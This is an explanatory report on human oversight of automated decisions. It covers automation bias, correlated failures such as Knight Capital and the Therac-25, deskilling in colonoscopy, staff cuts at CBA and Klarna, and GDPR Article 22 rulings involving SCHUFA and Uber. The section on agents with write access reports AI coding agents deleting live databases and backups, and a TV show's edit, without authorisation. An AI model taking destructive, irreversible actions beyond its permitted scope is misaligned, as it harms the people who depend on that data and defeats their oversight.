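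A person and a machine sometimes do work better together, although the EDPS lists this belief among the common false assumptions about oversight. Gaube and colleagues use the term synergy for cases where the two together outperform both the person alone and the machine alone. Most product trials set a less strict standard, since many test only whether people do better with the software than without it.

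Review improves on the software when reviewers correct more of its outputs than they spoil. The override arithmetic from the claims offices gives the change in accuracy as *ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that they spoil. In the knee experiment, the AI was wrong on about 9.1 percent of scans, and the clinicians corrected 67 percent of its errors and spoiled 0.7 percent of its correct diagnoses. They therefore corrected 6.1 scans in every hundred and spoiled 0.6, which raised accuracy from 90.9 percent to 96.4 percent.

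Suppose the same clinicians, with the same habits, check software that is wrong only 1 percent of the time. In every hundred cases, they would correct about 0.7 errors and introduce about 0.7, so overall accuracy would not change. In practice, *d* would probably fall too, because people find rare errors harder to spot. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If wrongly refusing a benefit does far more harm than wrongly granting one, review can still be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve overall accuracy.

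Three of the experiments allow a comparison of all the arrangements. The first two rows give the percentage of correct responses, and the last gives median scores from expert markers.

| Task | Machine alone | People alone | People with machine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated cockpit, 80 students | 88 | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| Knee scans, 40 clinicians | 90.9 | 87.2 | 96.4 |
| Written diagnostic cases, 50 physicians | 92 | 74 | 76 |

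The diagnostic cases come from a randomised trial of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. All the physicians had their usual digital resources, and half could also consult the model. Access to GPT-4 barely raised scores, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. Automation bias cannot explain the small gain, because physicians who copied good answers would have scored higher. The researchers suggested that some physicians had prompted the model badly, fixed on their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but did not test these explanations.

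Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, so its score of 92 percent is out of date. It is less clear whether physicians make better use of the newer models. In a search that ended in August 2026, Sánchez found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis with a language model. A better model makes fewer errors for physicians to catch, but rejecting its advice is also more likely to be a mistake, and greater accuracy alone doesn't help physicians recognise which advice to reject.

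Review and assistance have worked best in narrower tasks. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marked suspicious spots during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3 to 29.1 percent. AI-supported mammography also increased cancer detection in a large Swedish trial. Sánchez suggests that assistance works better in these tasks because the output is easier to check, though no trial has tested this directly. A doctor can judge a marked spot within seconds, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

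The knee scans don't fit that account perfectly, since the AI gave a diagnosis instead of marking a spot. But the clinicians could see the whole scan and reach their own diagnosis in about 14 seconds. They also knew things the AI did not. Working alone, they were right on about three quarters of the scans it got wrong, so combining the two could improve accuracy. A reviewer who sees only what the software saw lacks that advantage.

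Less skilled people usually gain the most from AI assistance. In the knee experiment, clinicians without sports medicine training improved from 79.0 to 95.5 percent, while experts improved from 96.5 to 98.2 percent. *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* reports that AI improved four trainee radiologists' performance. The researchers left experts out because the model's preliminary results did not justify including them. An organisation that buys such software for its beginners should not assume that they can also supervise it, because the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did worst when the suggestions were wrong.

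The doctors in the colonoscopy trials also carried out the whole examination themselves, with the software as an additional check. In a claims office or benefits agency, the software has often done the job already, and a person has two minutes to check the result. The success of the trials is therefore weak evidence that human review will work in those offices.

### From the laboratory to the office

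Most experimenters plant far more errors than a working system would make, because at a realistic error rate each participant would have to review too many cases. To show each radiologist 12 wrong suggestions at an error rate of 1 percent, Dratsch and colleagues would have needed 1,200 mammograms instead of 40. Researchers often raise the proportion of sick patients for the same reason. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, whereas ordinary screening in Sweden finds about five cases per 1,000 women.

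The laboratory figures may be too high or too low for real workplaces. People who keep meeting errors may grow suspicious and catch more than they would at work. But the radiologists in the mammography experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which encouraged them to trust the system, and no patient would suffer if they were careless. The experiments establish that automation bias exists, even among experts, but an insurer could not use their results to predict what percentage of wrong refusals its reviewers will approve.

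The tasks were also short. Skitka's students worked for little more than an hour, and the professionals in the hiring experiment made 12 choices. No participant in these studies faced a queue at the end of a long week, a production target, or a supervisor who would ask about an override, or had gone months without practising the task. Physicians warned in an editorial on the biased-model experiment that the time pressure clinicians face would probably make such errors worse.

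Few studies have measured review teams at their ordinary work. The trials with real patients mostly measured whether the software helped doctors find more disease, not how often doctors accepted its mistakes. Sánchez observes that researchers usually plan a trial to be large enough to detect a benefit, but seldom large enough to detect harm. Mistakes are also harder to identify in the offices where people check decisions about benefits, loans and jobs, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job, whereas a surgeon can eventually look inside the knee.

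## How operations become fragile

One wrong decision that a reviewer misses usually harms one person or wastes one payment, but an operation can also fail as a whole. An operation is fragile if a small fault can damage much of the work before anyone contains it, or if the work stops whenever the software does. Automation can make an operation fragile by repeating one fault across every case, separating the people who receive warnings from those who can stop the system, letting staff lose their skills, and removing the people who could take over.

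### One fault in every case

Suppose clerks in the claims office settle 1,000 claims a day by hand. Each claim has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and a mistake on one doesn't affect the others. The office averages ten mistakes a day and hardly ever makes more than 20. Software then replaces the clerks and settles every claim correctly on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining day it gets all 1,000 wrong because somebody loaded last year's policy terms. The software also averages ten mistakes a day, so a manager who looks only at the average would see no difference.

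The difference is how strongly errors are correlated. If *n* claims each have probability *p* of being wrong, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on any two of them, the variance of the daily number of errors is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. The standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is about three errors for the clerks, where *ρ* is 0, and just under 100 for the software, where *ρ* is 1. Even a correlation of 0.01 would more than triple the clerks' standard deviation, because an error on each claim would be weakly correlated with errors on 999 others.

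Clerks' mistakes are not fully independent, because clerks share training and managers, and a wrong memo can mislead a whole office. When students sorted blood cells, they made the same mistakes so often that a majority vote did worse than one student alone. But clerks start following a memo at different times, and one of them may question it. Software applies a wrong rule at once to every case the rule covers, which is how welfare agencies have made errors on a mass scale.

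A repeated fault is easier to trace and stop than scattered mistakes. Once somebody finds it, the office can search its records to identify every affected claim and stop the fault with one correction. That helps if the office can still undo the decisions.

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, could not undo its trades. In October 2011 its staff rehearsed disaster recovery over a weekend, using test data. On Monday morning one trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data, and its software generated price quotes from it. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight's managers restricted that one system and added a check of the test data to a list, but they did not ask whether other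 systems could also send wrong orders unchecked.

### Ninety-seven emails

Ten months later another system did. Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. It contained an old function, Power Peg, which originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders without limit if anything switched it on.

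In July 2012 Knight was preparing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July technicians installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth server. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

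At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not set these emails up as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody had the job of acting on them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. No reviewer could have approved trades one by one at that rate, so only someone watching the whole system, or an automatic limit, could have contained the error.

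Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in an account that temporarily held trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that would block orders. The monitoring screen lagged in heavy trading and raised no alarms. It also didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. Since the account held trades from several sources, the staff could not quickly tell where the growing position came from.

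The technicians could change the router but had no guidance on when to disconnect it, so they searched for the fault while it kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg there as well. Knight lost more than $460 million. The losses nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

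The remedies the SEC identified would have cost far less than Knight lost. A double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server, and a procedure for monitoring the emails could also have prevented the losses. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but nothing comparable on the router.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. The penalty was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, so a company that budgets only for fines can badly underestimate what weak oversight may cost it.

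Sending every warning to someone who can stop the system is not enough if most warnings are noise. In an opinion piece for C4ISRNET, a defence news site, Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often halted with poorly explained error messages, and the operator had to press P to proceed. Since the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. Flaws in its software led to six overdose accidents, three fatal. In one, an operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses.

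The Therac-25 operators saw the warnings and could stop treatment, while the warnings at Knight Capital went to people who had no reason to read them. A warning protects an operation only if it reaches someone who must respond, can stop the system, and has reason to believe that this warning is different from the many before it.

### When the doctors switch the software off

Stopping a system also leaves the work undone unless someone can do it without the system. Gaube and colleagues call taking over in this way "handover" and rank it as the least demanding of three ways oversight can be effective. The other two are detecting errors and having the person and machine together do better than either would alone. Even handover requires the person to understand the situation well enough to take control safely, and to have skills that Bainbridge warned would fade without practice.

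*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a rare study that measured that risk with real patients. It covered four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the tool.

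The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4 percent) before the software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The fall of six percentage points had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly use AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They did not observe this directly, and their study design leaves room for other explanations. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use or avoid AI, and the patients changed between the two periods. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed capacity for people on the waiting list. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795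 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI.

The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The study also did not include how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they had become less careful or just busier.

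Detection fell in all four centres, but most at the two that started with the highest rates. Better doctors may have had more skill to lose, or the drop may reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

In the same later period, doctors who had the software switched on found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the original 28.4 percent. If the doctors had only lost skill, one might expect the software to make up for it. The later patients may instead have had fewer adenomas to find, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues, however, suspect that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because routine exposure to it has weakened the doctors' unassisted performance,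 which serves as the comparison.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but dispute what it means. They distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can rely on software to find polyps gets less practice at finding them and may focus instead on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling periods of work with the AI switched off. Three members of the Polish team replied by letter that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

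A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since tested the hypothesis differently. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the software was introduced and 27.2 percent after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the rise disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors.

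The trial found no lasting loss of skill, but this does not directly contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without the software, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues, whose team includes one of the Polish study's senior researchers, suggest that the loss of skill may wear off after doctors stop using the software. The two teams also measured different outcomes, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

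The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a finding before and after, was 0.69 in Poland (plausible range 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for Norway's experienced doctors (0.76 to 1.12). Both results are consistent with a moderate loss of skill, but the Norwegian figures are not consistent with a loss as large as Poland's central estimate, at least for doctors who have gone back to working unaided. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of deskilling in clinical work and treats the Polish finding as an early signal.

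Neither study closely resembles the claims office. The Polish doctors still carried out every examination themselves, and did nearly half of them without AI even after it was introduced. A claims reviewer who approves outputs all day may not settle a single claim from scratch in a year. That reviewer's skills are unlikely to hold up better than the doctors' did, but nobody seems to have measured this. An employer would probably discover any decline only when the software stopped working.

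### When the staff have gone

Experienced reviewers can't keep an operation running by hand if there are too few of them. In the claims office, five reviewers have replaced the 29 people who used to settle 1,000 claims a day. If the software stops, those five can settle only 175 a day, about a sixth of what the office needs, even if they have kept all their skills. After ten working days the backlog reaches 8,250 claims, which would take the original staff of 29 more than eight days to clear if they did nothing else.

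Commonwealth Bank of Australia came close to a shortage of this kind without any breakdown. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which answers callers with automated speech. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls, by 2,000 a week according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

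According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, however, employees told the union that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and directing team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On 21 August the bank reversed the decision. According to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, a spokesperson said that the bank's initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised and let the employees choose whether to stay in their jobs, move to another role or leave. The union said managers had admitted failing to consider that the increase in calls would last for months. The union had an interest in presenting the reversal as a victory, but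 the bank's own statement confirms that it had misjudged how many people it needed.

The voice bot may have answered the simple calls as planned while demand rose for other reasons. Even if it did, callers still needed people whom the bank had decided to dismiss. The bank filled the gap for a while by using overtime and having team leaders answer phones, but team leaders cannot supervise while they are taking calls. The bank could correct its mistake quickly because it discovered the problem within weeks, before everyone had left. Some of the 45 had worked there for decades, and a new recruit could not have replaced that experience in a month.

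Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further before changing course. It stopped hiring anyone except engineers in December 2023. By May 2024, its chatbot was helping with two-thirds of customer service requests and doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. A year later, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human.

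This was less of a retreat from AI than many people thought. The company told Fortune that it was "very much still AI-first" and would continue not to replace most employees who left. It was testing a scheme in which people log in and work remotely when needed. Siemiatkowski hoped that they would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna already employed through contractors, as PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported. The scheme was therefore not meant to replace the chatbot. CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* also describes the change as a refinement of the strategy. By early 2026, Klarna said the software was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

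Klarna's service declined gradually rather than going down, and the company had kept some human agents to rebuild from. Agents who log in on demand could make a good fallback, because Klarna can call on more of them in an emergency without paying them to wait. But enough of them would have to be free on the same day, and they would have to know how to resolve the difficult cases that now stay with the chatbot or go to someone else. Klarna has not published a test of whether the agents would meet either condition.

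Both companies reduced or froze their human workforce based on what the software appeared to be handling, and learned only afterwards what those people had been contributing. A claims office could avoid this mistake by keeping its clerks until it had measured the work that remained, including on a day when the software was down. Keeping them costs money every month, and the benefit doesn't show until something fails.

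### Agents that can delete the records

In the claims office, someone can at least reopen a wrong decision. AI agents with write access, meaning permission to change or delete data, can destroy the records people would need to correct a mistake.

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and recent backups in nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login credentials, and it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting the storage volume that held both.

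Customers of Jer Crane, the founder, could not run their businesses without the software. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives a 30-hour timeline of the events, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Staff began rebuilding what they could by hand. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the company eventually recovered its data, but advises caution about the details because some of them come from the chatbot's own account of what it did.

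TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that Crane criticised the agent but put more weight on the arrangements around it. Railway, the company that hosted the data, carried out the deletion command without asking anyone to confirm it. The backups were on the same volume as the original data, so they were deleted too. PocketOS also had not realised that the agent's credentials gave it access well beyond the test environment.

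The separate backup would have been the most dependable of these protections. A confirmation helps only if a person reads it and understands that the volume contains live data, and someone who approves an agent's requests all day may respond as the Therac-25 operators did. A backup that the agent can't reach limits the damage even if nobody is paying attention.

A second incident from 2026 is less well documented. In October, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of the coming season of a Swedish reality competition show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent was working unsupervised and had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The backup reportedly failed as well, so months of editing were lost a few weeks before the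 broadcast. If the reports are right, the producers, like PocketOS, had no one who had to approve the deletion and no copy that survived it.

### Fewer errors and larger failures

Automation often makes operations more reliable, and a list of disasters can't disprove that. People also lose files, delete databases and type the wrong number into a trading screen. News stories rarely mention the thousands of orders that a router handled correctly the previous week. In the simulated cockpit, the knee scans and the colonoscopy trials, people did better with software than without it. Some AI tools for colonoscopy also reduce differences between doctors' assessments, according to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*.

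An operation can be fragile even when all of this is true, because a low average error rate doesn't limit the size of the worst failure. Suppose the claims office handles 1,000 claims a day, and its clerks got about 30 of them (3 percent) wrong, rarely more than 50. The software that replaces them normally gets only ten a day wrong, but on one day in 500 a fault spoils all 1,000. The software averages about 12 errors a day, 60 percent fewer than the clerks, but its worst day is around 20 times as bad as theirs.

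Whether that trade is a good one depends on how the harm adds up. If each wrong claim costs the same small sum to correct, and the office has people to correct it, the average is the right measure and the software is clearly better. The bad day does more harm than its share of the errors would suggest if the five remaining reviewers have to redo 1,000 claims by hand, which would take them nearly six working days while new claims arrive. A good average over the preceding 499 days doesn't make up for the bad day if it can bankrupt the company or leave thousands of families without food.

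When tools reduce the differences between doctors, patients get a more equal standard of care, but a shared error becomes harder to notice because no colleague reaches a different answer. The same review of colonoscopy mentions a 39 percent increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which are generally harmless. Each removal may look like ordinary caution to the doctor who performs it, so someone has to compare many examinations to see that the software is encouraging unnecessary procedures.

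The size of a failure depends roughly on how many cases go wrong each minute, how many minutes pass before someone stops the system, and how much irreversible harm each case does. Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute. Assuming, as an approximation, that they built up evenly, a shutdown after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million, though it would not have made the fault less likely. The SEC similarly wrote that, without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

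By capping how much the system may do before a person reviews its work, or by keeping backups where the system cannot access them, an organisation can limit its worst failure without making the software more accurate. Better accuracy does little to limit that failure and may make it worse, because a system that rarely goes wrong gives managers good reason to cut the staff, training and spare capacity that would contain a fault. Managers see the savings in every monthly budget but may not see the added risk for years.

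Stopping a system quickly can also do harm. Knight could have disconnected its router and lost some business for a morning, but a benefits agency that switches off its software leaves people waiting for money. An official who suspects a fault but has no other way to process claims will be tempted to let the system run until somebody is certain. Stop procedures and drills are of limited use to such an agency. Having enough people who can carry on the work by hand makes it easier to stop early, when stopping would do the most good.

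## When data protection law treats a human reviewer as absent

An organisation that gives its reviewers too little time to judge a case also takes a legal risk. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law puts extra conditions on significant decisions made by software alone. These conditions still apply if an employee approves the result but merely passes on what the software produced, because courts and regulators treat the decision as if no person had taken part. Many organisations assume that an employee's approval is enough to avoid the conditions.

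Suppose the software in the claims office refuses a claim, and a reviewer confirms the refusal after a glance. The office's records show a human decision, but a court that asked what the reviewer did could conclude that the office had been making automated decisions for years without meeting any of the conditions for them.

### The elements of Article 22

The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 applies only when three conditions are all met.

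The first requirement is a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the term broadly enough to cover many kinds of acts that affect a person. The preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

The decision must also be solely automated. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid the rule just by having someone handle the file. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on Dutch case law, that the human involvement can't be merely symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

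Finally, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. Ending someone's contract has a legal effect. Refusing a loan may not change an applicant's legal rights, but it can still affect the person significantly.

When all three conditions hold, Article 22 prohibits the decision unless an exception applies. An organisation can break this rule even if nobody has objected, because the CJEU interprets the "right" as a prohibition in principle. There are three exceptions:

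- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU requires the same minimum from any national law that authorises automated decisions. Tighter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data or ethnic origin. The organisation must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

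A reviewer can therefore have two roles under Article 22. A reviewer who takes a real part before the decision is made keeps that decision outside the rule. If nobody does, and the organisation relies on an exception, it will usually need someone who can reconsider the result afterwards. For example, an insurer whose customers have consented to automated refusals still needs someone who can reopen a refusal when a customer complains. In both roles, the reviewer must be able to depart from the software's answer.

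The article does not specify how organisations should equip that person, although the EU AI Act and the Platform Work Directive are more specific for some systems.

### When a score is already the decision

The *OQ* case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. OQ asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but withheld the individual factors and their weights, citing business confidentiality. It added that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

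The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ challenged the refusal before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit agency makes a decision under Article 22 when it produces a score that plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit, even if a bank later issues the refusal. SCHUFA had an arguable case that it only prepared the decision, since it hadn't refused anybody a loan. But the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applied to a bank with an insufficient score, the bank refused in almost all cases.

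The court was worried that dividing a decision between two companies would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The ruling's reach depends on the facts. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders drew on the scores. The CJEU did not measure this itself or set a percentage above which reliance becomes strong. It also did not rule that SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether a German statute validly authorised the scoring, and it had serious doubts because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

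A bank's claim that it had examined every applicant independently and just happened to refuse the people with poor scores would be hard to believe if the bank had little information besides the score and didn't know how the agency had arrived at it.

The same reasoning could apply to an insurer that buys fraud scores from a supplier. If the insurer's reviewers refuse nearly every claim with a high score, the supplier may be making automated decisions about people it has never dealt with. The insurer can't assume that employing reviewers exempts either company from the rules on automated decisions.

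### Uber's risk team in Kraków

In *OQ*, the question was which company had made the decision. In the Dutch courts, drivers and the ride-hailing company Uber disputed whether Uber's employees had taken any real part in making decisions.

Uber told four drivers that it had permanently deactivated their accounts for fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, software first applied dozens of rules to look for fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then confirmed or ruled it out. Internal protocols required them to consider facts and circumstances beyond the software's information before they decided.

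As described, Uber's review process was better than many. Uber had a specialised team with written instructions, and two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this description and found "meaningful human intervention", according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had said its risk team in Kraków manually investigated every fraud signal. According to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and then used the conversation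 to decide whether to make the block permanent.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before deactivating the account, and the court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible. The court looked at what had happened in each case, so a general description of the review process was not enough, and the same company could comply with Article 22 for one driver and break it for three others.

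Uber lost because the court found that it had not adequately explained how its employees influenced the decisions. The judgment doesn't establish that the Kraków team approved everything the software flagged. The team may have investigated carefully and kept poor records, or Uber may have presented its evidence badly. The ruling fits the wider GDPR principle that organisations must be able to demonstrate their compliance.

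An interview is good evidence of human review because the driver can add information that the software didn't have. Other kinds of evidence would probably do too. Uber would have had a much stronger case if it had produced records of drivers whom the software had flagged and the team had cleared, with reasons. Signatures from two employees don't provide that evidence, because the employees would have signed even if neither had looked at the file.

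### The right to an explanation

The court also required Uber to tell the three drivers which factors it took into account in the decisions and how much weight these carried at an aggregate level, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The court held that Uber had failed to justify withholding everything, though it did not dismiss these concerns altogether.

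Metikoš also criticises the court for limiting this right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, although the wording of the GDPR allows a broader reading. In 2020 Austria's data protection authority had granted a similar request even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes.

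On the Dutch reading, a company gains a lot by persuading a court that its human review is genuine, because the prohibition no longer applies and the person also loses this right to an explanation. Someone who suspects that the review was a formality then has less information to prove it with.

Uber did not comply with the order. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two of the drivers, from the UK and Portugal, a proper explanation. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) notes that the court found its explanation to a third driver sufficient. The total covered 146 days at €4,000 a day and would keep growing until Uber complied.

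Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for disobeying the order to explain its decisions, not for the token human review itself. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the union that backed the drivers, Uber had supplied more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling. It also repeated its argument that the decisions weren't automated, which the appeal court had already rejected. The union is not neutral, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's record of the case, gives the same amount and reason for the penalty.

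### A fine for having no reviewer

In a separate case, the Dutch data protection authority gave Uber a much larger fine of €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically and telling drivers too little about it. The decision, dated 17 August 2026, covered events between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

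Uber's systems temporarily suspended some of the drivers on suspicion of fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips without intending to complete them. They also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, if the ratings stayed low, deactivated them permanently, the authority found. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, states in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) that all of these counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

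In the Court of Appeal case, employees had reviewed the deactivations, and the dispute was over whether their review was more than symbolic. In the later case, the authority found no human review to assess. Article 22 applies the same rule to both situations because it treats a symbolic review as no review, but the remedies differ. A company whose review is symbolic might need to give its reviewers more time, information and power, and to keep evidence of what they do, while a company with no review has to add a human reviewer or find an exception that allows it to decide without one.

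The Dutch authority counted Uber's temporary suspensions as decisions in themselves, because a driver whose account is blocked cannot take rides or earn money through Uber. This matters well beyond ride-hailing, since many organisations freeze an account or a payment automatically, ask an employee to investigate afterwards, and may regard only the employee's conclusion as the decision. The claims office would face the same question if its software stopped a customer's disability payments on suspicion of fraud and the file then waited two weeks for a reviewer. The customer would go without the money for those two weeks, however careful the reviewer was.

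Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported for Reuters that the company says its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. Uber said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review, and it denied ever having automated permanent deactivations. On low ratings, the company and the regulator disagree about both what happened and what the law requires.

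The company added that few drivers were affected, and that in 2021 it had deactivated 126 in Europe because of low ratings. That figure covers only one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it doesn't show how many people the whole case concerned. The authority said it had calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, which helps explain how the fine could be so large relative to the number of drivers.

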